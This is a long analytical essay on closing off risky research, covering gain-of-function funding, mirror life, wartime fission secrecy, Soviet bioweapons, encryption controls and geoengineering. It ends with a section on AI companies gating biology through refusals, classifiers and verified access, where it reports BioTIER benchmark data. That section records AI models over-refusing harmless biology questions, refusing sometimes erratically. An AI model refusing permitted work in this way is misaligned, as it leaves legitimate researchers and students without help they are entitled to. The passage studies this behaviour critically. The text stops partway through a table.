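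This reasoning supports a narrow closure much better than a broad one. The figures are for flu viruses that can already spread widely or might be made to, and they don't apply to antibodies or to a slow, treatable infection like tuberculosis. By the accounting rule given earlier, a closure can be worthwhile despite substantial displacement if the targeted work has little benefit, but each tuberculosis project it stops makes it harder to justify.

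Supporters also object that, under the earlier rules, an agency that wanted to fund a project had a large say in whether the project needed special review. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has said that agencies will no longer judge their own work. The dispute over research in Wuhan shows why the earlier arrangement troubled people.

### What is known about the funding of work in Wuhan

In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers modified a bat virus and reported that the altered virus could infect human cells.

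People agree on these facts but disagree about whether the 2014 pause should have stopped the experiment. Critics say it enhanced a virus and should have faced review. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change did not make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly agreed with this second group and found that neither the pause nor the 2017 review rules applied. The two sides disagree partly about what "enhanced" means and partly about how confidently anyone could have predicted the result.

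In 2023 the health department's inspector general concluded that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively and that EcoHealth had submitted a required report almost two years late. The department later barred both the Wuhan institute and EcoHealth from federal funding. EcoHealth has denied that it conducted gain-of-function research as the rules defined it.

The claim that research in Wuhan caused the Covid-19 pandemic remains unproven. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic minority found that both a research accident and a natural origin remained plausible. The debate over NIH's funding decision doesn't depend on how the pandemic began, since an agency can misjudge an experiment even if it harms no one.

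NIH awarded the grant for the work in Wuhan several months before the American pause began, so the timing doesn't support some people's claim that the pause pushed dangerous research to China. A more defensible criticism is that the pause didn't stop the work because officials read its terms narrowly.

### Foreign laboratories and private money

In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a map of worldwide research that adds functions to pathogens or removes functions from them. Its analysts used machine learning to find relevant papers and had specialists check them. The analysts found that scientists in many countries do this work. American institutions contribute the largest share, and Chinese institutions are also prominent.

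The US produces so much of the published research that a US funding rule can affect a large part of it, but displaced projects could move to existing laboratories abroad. The map doesn't show what share would move, because measuring that would require comparing each country's work before and after a closure. It also counts many studies that nobody considers dangerous, and leaves out secret and unpublished work.

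The earlier closures also affected foreign laboratories that relied on American money. Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands had to wait because NIH partly funded it. The 2026 policy ends federal funding for life science research in countries such as China, and elsewhere requires foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards to receive funding. Ending a grant stops the United States from paying for risky work, but the laboratory then no longer has to follow American conditions. In Wuhan, poor supervision had already weakened those conditions.

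Privately funded research is the larger gap within the United States. According to a 2023 estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Much of this is probably routine testing of drugs and vaccines, so companies don't necessarily do a quarter of the research that worries regulators. It can also be unclear whether research counts as privately or federally funded. In 2022, scientists at Boston University made a hybrid of two coronavirus strains. NIH officials said they should have been told in advance, but the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

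The reporting duty in the 2026 policy would have brought such an experiment to NIH's attention. It doesn't cover companies without federal money, though the government "strongly" encourages them to adopt similar checks. It also warns that not doing so may affect later applications for federal grants and contracts. That warning gives a vaccine company that hopes to sell to the government a reason to comply, but it has little effect on firms that don't plan to seek federal grants or contracts.

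### Mirror life

All the closures above came after scientists had shown that they could do the work, but governments and scientists are trying to close off mirror life before anyone can create it. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

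In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to mirror-image ones. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack mirror bacteria. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

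Several of the scientists who wanted to stop research on mirror life had a professional interest in it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Her warning is more persuasive because she abandoned her own work rather than only asking rivals to abandon theirs. But the warning still rests on reasoning from what biologists know about ordinary organisms. Sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to spread in nature, and no one can settle the question by experiment without creating the organism.

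There were good reasons to act early. No company sells products that depend on mirror bacteria, and few laboratories have the skills to work towards making them, so a closure now would prevent little useful research and might be fairly easy to maintain. The scientists took a risk by publishing their reasons, which drew the attention of anyone who might want to use mirror bacteria as a weapon, but they could hardly have asked an entire field to change course without explaining why.

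Scientists disagree more about which steps toward a complete mirror organism should be off limits. Mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and some could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 2024 warning did not recommend ending this work. Larger cell components are harder to judge, above all a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror-image drugs much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

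Supporters of an early limit argue that once the components exist, many more groups could attempt the final step, so a rule against that step alone might come too late. Those who prefer a later limit say an early one would sacrifice real medical research to prevent a danger that is still remote. Huxiu reports that some scientists think any ban is premature. Embryologists faced a similar choice over the 14-day limit, but they could base it on a visible event, the appearance of the primitive streak, whereas the path to a mirror cell has no equally obvious stopping point.

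The 2026 US policy covers mirror life in a single footnote, which adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the prohibited work that makes an agent more harmful. It doesn't mention mirror molecules or ribosomes. A scientist who applied for money to build a mirror ribosome would have to judge whether the project could lead to a mirror organism and, if so, send it to the new board. The board's first decisions may therefore settle which mirror-life research is prohibited in the United States, at least when it is federally funded. A company could still try to build a complete mirror cell with private money, and no government had passed a law against doing so when Huxiu published its report in September 2026.

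## Research that continued in secret, abroad or in private firms

After attempts to restrict nuclear fission, biological weapons, cryptography and solar geoengineering, work continued in government projects, behind civilian cover, in foreign companies and in start-ups. Case histories can show where research went after it left the public record, but it is harder to tell how much of it went there because of the restrictions.

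### Nuclear fission: the failed pact of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began trying to keep nuclear research secret years before anyone discovered fission. In the early 1930s he thought of a chain reaction, in which particles released by one atomic nucleus set off reactions in others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

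In January 1939, Szilard heard in New York that scientists in Germany had split uranium. A chain reaction now seemed possible if each splitting nucleus released neutrons that could split more. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls writing to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February. He suggested that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if such neutrons were found. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered a similar suggestion with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and didn't mention secrecy.

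Only Joliot's team in France and the Columbia group were doing the crucial experiment, on the neutrons released by fission. Joliot's team reported in March that fission releases neutrons, but nobody had yet published how many. Columbia held back its own papers while Szilard's circle proposed a plan to Joliot. Scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington were willing to cooperate.

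Joliot refused in early April to withhold publication. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American news report that seemed to reveal the discovery, although it concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission.

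On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then began official research. Weart thinks Szilard had come very close to succeeding. But success might not have lasted long, because German scientists had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves.

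### What secrecy about fission gained and gave away

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans continued until mid-1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, without government involvement, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before publishing them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release such work.

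Two of the withheld results could have been very useful to Germany. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as the moderator a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing them. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Seeing the American figure in print might have led them to check their own. The other result was a prediction by Louis Turner of Princeton that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. This was the easiest route to a bomb. Turner delayed his paper after Szilard wrote to him.

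Secrecy also hurt the Allies. French physicists who escaped to England, and the British who followed their lead, also continued to see carbon as an unlikely choice. The secrecy was also incomplete. In June 1940, two scientists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, because they hadn't connected their work with fission.

The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Their report appeared in the American journal Physical Review in 1940, but this important paper then dropped out of public view, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's website. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons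 and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Readers of American magazines could also have noticed the censorship. During the war, TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and pointed out that Physical Review now came out once a month instead of twice.

Moscow had other clues besides Flerov's letter, which was probably not the most important one. *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) describes how Soviet spies reported a large British and American effort soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. In February of that year, the physicist V.A. Maslov had already proposed military research on atomic energy to the defence commissar. His *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) based its case on recent papers, most of them published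 abroad. The papers that physicists had published before the silence therefore helped the Soviet Union as well.

Secrecy probably helped the Allies more than it hurt them. Publishing the results on carbon and plutonium would have shown a rival what to build, and the Soviet government learned of the Allied project from its spies anyway. It is uncertain how much secrecy slowed Germany, because the German project also had far fewer resources than the American one.

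After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists argued there was "no secret to be kept". Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* summarises their view that Soviet scientists could discover the same facts and that secrecy would slow them only slightly. Secrecy could still have helped during the war, because a year's delay matters more in a war than in a decades-long rivalry.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

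In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty against them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. For more than 20 years it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to the University of Maryland (2019).

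The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it by continuing to develop and produce weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the leadership approved a large expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to start production before a major war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Soviet scientists used the new molecular genetics to try to make pathogens deadlier, hardier and resistant to antibiotics, but the stockpiles in 1990 still held conventional strains.

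The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and the decision to expand it came before the ban, so the treaty did not cause either. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to try to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision to expand. He also found no mention of it in the Politburo and Central Committee papers he consulted, but these date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

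The treaty gave other countries little chance of detecting the breach. The British draft had banned research and provided for inspections of suspect sites, and the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Leaving research legal spared scientists studying the same pathogens for medical reasons, but it also gave weapons scientists an innocent explanation for much of their work. Part of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that produced medicines and vaccines. FAS's *Biopreparat* reports that the organisation's staff split their work about evenly between new weapons and cures. Even an inspector visiting one of these laboratories might have had trouble telling weapons research from medical research.

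In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no way to check without inspections. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain.

The programme continued even after Britain and the United States learned of it. British and American leaders and diplomats raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia agreed that year to open its military sites to foreign visitors, but talks on the details collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to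 them when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

The American and British programmes had both ended before the treaty existed. The treaty made those decisions legally binding, so later governments would have found them harder to reverse, and most other countries have since accepted the same obligation. It also gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand that Moscow stop. Western aid later helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and Leitenberg finds that virtually no weapons technology spread from the programme to other countries. It is unclear how many other governments would have built biological weapons without the ban, because a government that decided against building them had no reason to say so.

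### Cryptography: restrictions on scholars and exporters

The Soviet Union could hide its programme partly because the government employed everyone involved. American officials who tried to restrict cryptography, the science of codes, had to deal with university researchers and later with a worldwide software industry.

Governments had long done most of the serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The following year an employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wrote to a professional society of engineers to warn that presenting such research to foreigners might violate arms export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented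 his students' papers himself because a university lawyer was worried about the risk to the students.

In 1978 the US government placed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, under the law that had made the wartime patent controls permanent. After academics protested, it withdrew the order within months. A committee of scholars and officials then recommended that authors voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but open research continued, and by the 1990s cryptography was an international academic subject.

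The government had more success controlling encryption products. Until 1996 it treated most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. An eavesdropper may have to try about a trillion keys to break 40-bit encryption, and each extra bit doubles that number, so 56-bit encryption has 65,536 times as many possible keys. New rules in late 1996 let companies export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop versions with "recovery" features, which would give someone other than the user a way to unlock the data.

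Opponents said that foreign companies would sell what Americans could not. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, which updated a survey that some of them had begun in 1993. They searched the web and trade publications, and asked specialist mailing lists for information.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption products made outside the US | 656 | 805 |
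| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Products from Britain | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |
| Products from Mexico | 1 | 6 |

At least 167 of the 805 foreign encryption products in the survey used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. This is strong evidence that foreign buyers could get good encryption without an American supplier.

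The growth in foreign encryption products is much weaker evidence that the controls pushed work abroad. The internet was growing rapidly, and foreign companies would have written encryption software even if the United States had exported freely. Some of the growth may also come from better searching. All five of Mexico's additional products came from a company founded in 1996, so the earlier survey may have missed some that already existed. The American industry had not moved abroad either. The 1997 survey found 963 American products, 59 percent of the world total. Hoffman and colleagues, who had some funding from an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, left the causes of foreign growth to future research.

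Individual companies provide better evidence of cause. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Some foreign companies told customers on their websites that American products came with red tape and weak security. The same committee concluded that the difference between American and foreign controls was a serious factor in success but "not the only" one. A displacement rate would include only products from companies like Brokat, so the figure of 805 is nearer to an upper limit.

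A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated the market, but that export controls on encryption may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary programs. The second finding is persuasive because the NSA had an interest in keeping the controls. Weaker security would have affected Americans too, since a company that could export only weak encryption had a reason to sell the same version at home.

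New rules in January 2000 let companies export most encryption after a government review, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Officials still controlled sales of strong products to foreign governments and countries of concern. Whether the earlier limits were worthwhile depends on how many foreign messages they let the NSA read, and no public record gives that number.

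### Solar geoengineering: cancelled experiments and new companies

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The method scientists have studied most would spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Critics fear it would have unequal effects around the world and weaken efforts to cut emissions. Temperatures could also rise very quickly if a country stopped after decades of use.

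Harvard's SCoPEx project was meant to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2019 the university appointed an outside committee to advise on it. The first flight, planned for June 2021 over northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard announced in 2024, in Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, that the lead scientist had given up the experiment. DW reports that opponents had also helped stop a university experiment in Britain.

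In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico responded by banning such releases over its territory. DW later reported that the company had launched 213 balloons.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in March 2023, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and the equipment to disperse them. It raised $60 million of that in a single round in October 2025. Young (2026) reported in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that its backers include the Agnelli family's investment company. Stardust required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. Hiar (2026) reported in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that in May 2026 the company revealed that the particles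 were made of silica and posted six papers about its methods. Stardust is seeking patents and hopes to sell the system to governments.

No one has shown that either company took over a project that a university had to drop, so it isn't clear that opposition drove the research out of universities and into companies. Two of Stardust's three founders had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government, and Harvard expected to use the SCoPEx equipment for unrelated studies of the stratosphere. Investors who expect governments to pay for cooling might have backed Stardust even if SCoPEx had gone ahead.

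Public research also continued. Harvard still has a solar geoengineering programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £57 million, or about $78 million, on 26 projects, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. That is about as much as Stardust has raised in total. Outdoor tests have been slower to start. ARIA (2026) reported in April that it was still looking for suitable sites for three of its planned experiments and had not confirmed any location in Britain.

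The more convincing criticism is that opposition most affected the work that was most closely supervised. SCoPEx had an advisory committee and never released any particles, while the start-up Make Sunsets put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere with no comparable oversight. Community groups have less influence over a start-up with its own balloons than over a university or a national space company. Shuchi Talati, who leads a nonprofit focused on solar geoengineering governance, told Hiar that Stardust "cannot create their own principles and then applaud themselves for following them".

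Stardust says it will deploy its system only if governments authorise it. In 2025 it planned to test particles inside an aircraft in the stratosphere in April 2026, but SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* cites later reports that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. Supporters of a ban can also point out that companies still need customers. According to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), Make Sunsets had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

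Hundreds of researchers have signed a call to end public funding for this research, but by late 2026 the field was becoming more organised. More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. The cancelled experiments can explain only a small part of this uncertainty, since SCoPEx would have measured how particles behave in a small plume, not how the climate would respond.

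### Which cases people remember

These four histories are all well known because of a dramatic event: a bomb, a defector, a political fight or a large investment. Closures that quietly succeeded leave little history, and secret programmes without a defector like Pasechnik may never have come to light. These gaps bias the record in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger.

One way to correct for the bias towards famous examples is to search for technologies that people could have developed but didn't. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been doing this and reports a preliminary list of about 160 cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need more research. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because unbuilt technologies get little attention. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet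 Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. For centuries, people in England didn't build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but weaker evidence that closures hold. In many cases, the government or company that owned a project cancelled it because it cost too much, worked badly or had a better alternative, and no outside body had to forbid it. Some of the explanations are also open to dispute. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the limits of their batteries may be enough to explain it. He also credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam War era, but, as with biological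 weapons, the main user stopped before the treaty. American cloud seeding over Vietnam ended in 1972, and countries did not sign the treaty against such methods until 1977.

A list of cases of restraint can't show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the technologies that people went on to build. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since historians have tried to count every country that pursued or seriously considered them. Maas puts the number of such programmes at between 31 and 38. Only ten countries are known to have built a weapon, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. By that count, roughly 70 percent of the programmes ended without a bomb. Some governments stopped because of treaties or pressure from allies, and others because of cost or a change of regime, so the figure doesn't measure how often a ban made countries give up.

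## AI models as gatekeepers of biology: what refusal tests show

AI companies now close parts of biology by having their models refuse questions. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about saponin, the two biologists lost the model's help with that task, although no law forbade the experiment and no funder withdrew a grant. Such a loss matters more as the models improve. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

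### How a company gates a science

The most basic method is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. Many companies add a safety classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic writes rules for what its biology classifier should catch, uses them to produce training examples, and then trains and tests the classifier. A classifier can block a harmless request or let a harmful one through. Anthropic prefers the first mistake, so it designs the classifier to block some requests that are very likely harmless.

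When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. The user can still get an answer instead of a refusal, but from a model with less skill in biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. It expected this to frustrate biologists, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a narrower classifier, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own tests. The change mostly helped students, doctors and people who wanted to understand a lab result. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

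The restrictions have widened as the models have become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed its new protections narrowly at certain tasks related to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. The company can't say the same of its current models, so it now restricts a wide range of dual-use questions as a precaution.

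Companies also ban accounts, which lets them act on a pattern that no single question would reveal. But a ban may not last. One operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 was using its models again within days.

### Who can get verified access

Scientists who need restricted answers can apply for verified access. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI sets out its conditions in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

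| Scheme | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals whose organisation Anthropic has approved | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations that pass checks on their identity, purpose and internal controls | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
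| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organisations that need more advanced help with life science research | OpenAI's most capable models for biology |

Mythos is the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* described Anthropic's life science programme as invitation-only after the two models came out in September.

Both companies approve organisations instead of individual scientists. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approved organisation chooses which of its teams get access. OpenAI requires the research to fit the applying institution's mission. The institution must have ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who monitors use of the programme. It must also report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

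A large university or drug company probably has most of these controls already, but an independent scientist or a three-person start-up probably doesn't. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another OpenAI scheme, which accepts only "select institutions" that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. In earlier closures, small firms and less prominent universities often lost the most, and the same could easily happen with verified access.

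Access also depends on location. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported that when Fable 5 returned to users worldwide in July, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations and trusted partners. Anthropic offers no service in some countries, so scientists there have no legitimate way to use its models, however harmless their work.

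Financial support for research usually doesn't loosen the safeguards. Anthropic gives free credits to academic and nonprofit researchers, but recipients must follow the same usage policy as everyone else and get no access to non-public models. Under Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, however, projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may qualify for an exemption.

Scientists have few ways to appeal. OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, and its terms describe no appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says the company may check a user's identity records when reviewing an appeal, so users can contest some account decisions. None of these documents describes a way to appeal when a model refuses a single question. By comparison, the US policy of July 2026 promises scientists with borderline projects a ruling, normally within 90 days.

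The companies also have their own interests in biology. *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results that Anthropic had obtained partly with Mythos. At the time, Anthropic was still blocking life science research in its most capable model, and was deciding which outside laboratories could use a tool its own researchers already had. But it also wants biologists as customers, which gives it a reason to block no more than it thinks necessary. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, instead of relying on voluntary talks with companies.

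### What BioTIER measured

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published BioTIER in July 2026 to measure how often AI models refuse harmless biology requests and how often they answer dangerous ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers, and reviewers checked each prompt three times.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer, according to Marshall and colleagues |
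|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Only specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

For an ordinary user, a model should therefore refuse the first 398 prompts and answer the other 144. Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. A panel of three AI models, at least two of which were among the 52 tested, judged whether each reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A full answer with a warning attached counted as an answer. The three judges agreed about 96 percent of the time.

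Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts. They differed far more on the hazardous ones.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98% or more |

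The models that refused the largest number of hazardous prompts also refused the largest number of harmless ones, but the size of this tradeoff varied widely. Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more hazardous prompts than Opus 4.8, and at least 14 more harmless ones. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 percent of hazardous prompts to refusing 73.5 percent, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. No model refused more than 90 percent of the hazardous prompts and still answered nearly all of the harmless ones.

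Most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests. Ten of the 24 harmless topics were in areas such as virology, biosafety and biological weapons, which the specialists included to find out where each model starts refusing. Marshall and colleagues take this as a sign that the safeguards are too strict at the margin but don't restrict biology in general. That is a fair description for the average student, but much of the ordinary work of scientists who study infectious diseases is at the margin, so the wrongful refusals affect them most. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which could affect teaching and policy work.

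Some refusals of hazardous prompts would also block legitimate research. More than a third of these prompts are in the middle tier, which Marshall and colleagues think models should answer for verified researchers. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 hazardous prompts, so it must have refused at least 90 percent of the middle tier. BioTIER counts these refusals as correct because the model couldn't know who was asking, even though a virologist without verified access would have been refused too.

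Even the four strictest models answered some hazardous prompts. For each of them, more than 40 percent of the hazardous prompts it answered were on the same topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

BioTIER records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm. It also doesn't measure the harm done when a model wrongly refuses a harmless question. Marshall and colleagues plan to study both.

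### Refusals that change within a week

A company can change what a model refuses after releasing it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests that began in October. On 29 October Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered 56.7 percent, or about 28 more of the 144 prompts, while still refusing about 99 percent of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, went from refusing 88.5 percent of the hazardous prompts to refusing about 80 percent in a month.

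In both cases the change came from blocks the company applies outside the model, so it could adjust them without retraining the model. This makes mistakes much quicker to correct than in older closures. Opus 5.5 improved within a week, while NIH waited more than a year after the reassuring evidence of 1977 before it substantially relaxed its recombinant DNA rules.

Even so, Opus 5.5 was much stricter than its predecessors. In May, Opus 4.8 had answered more than 86 percent of the same harmless prompts. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. As a result, biologists who switched to Opus 5.5 from an earlier Opus model got a more capable assistant that refused more of their questions.

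Frequent changes also make it hard for scientists to learn which questions a model will answer, so they can't plan months of work around it. In his post on bede.im, Constantinides calls Claude's sensitivity "erratic". He writes that in one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

A refusal sets a researcher back far less than losing a grant, so fear of refusals should do little to deter legitimate research. The threat of an account ban could deter more. Anthropic warns scientists who receive free credits that it will act if an organisation's requests break its policy too often. A virology group might avoid legitimate questions to stay well below that limit, particularly if it has seen the classifier flag harmless ones. There is no good evidence yet on whether groups do this.

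### What a gate does to a million requests

Dangerous requests are probably very rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate gate stops will be harmless. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, but suppose, as an illustration, that 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous. At the rates for Opus 5.5 on 5 November, the gate would stop 99 of them and let one through. It would also stop 43.3 percent of the other 999,900, or about 433,000 harmless requests.

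| Gate | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 100 | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 on 29 October | 99 | 627,000 | 6,300 |
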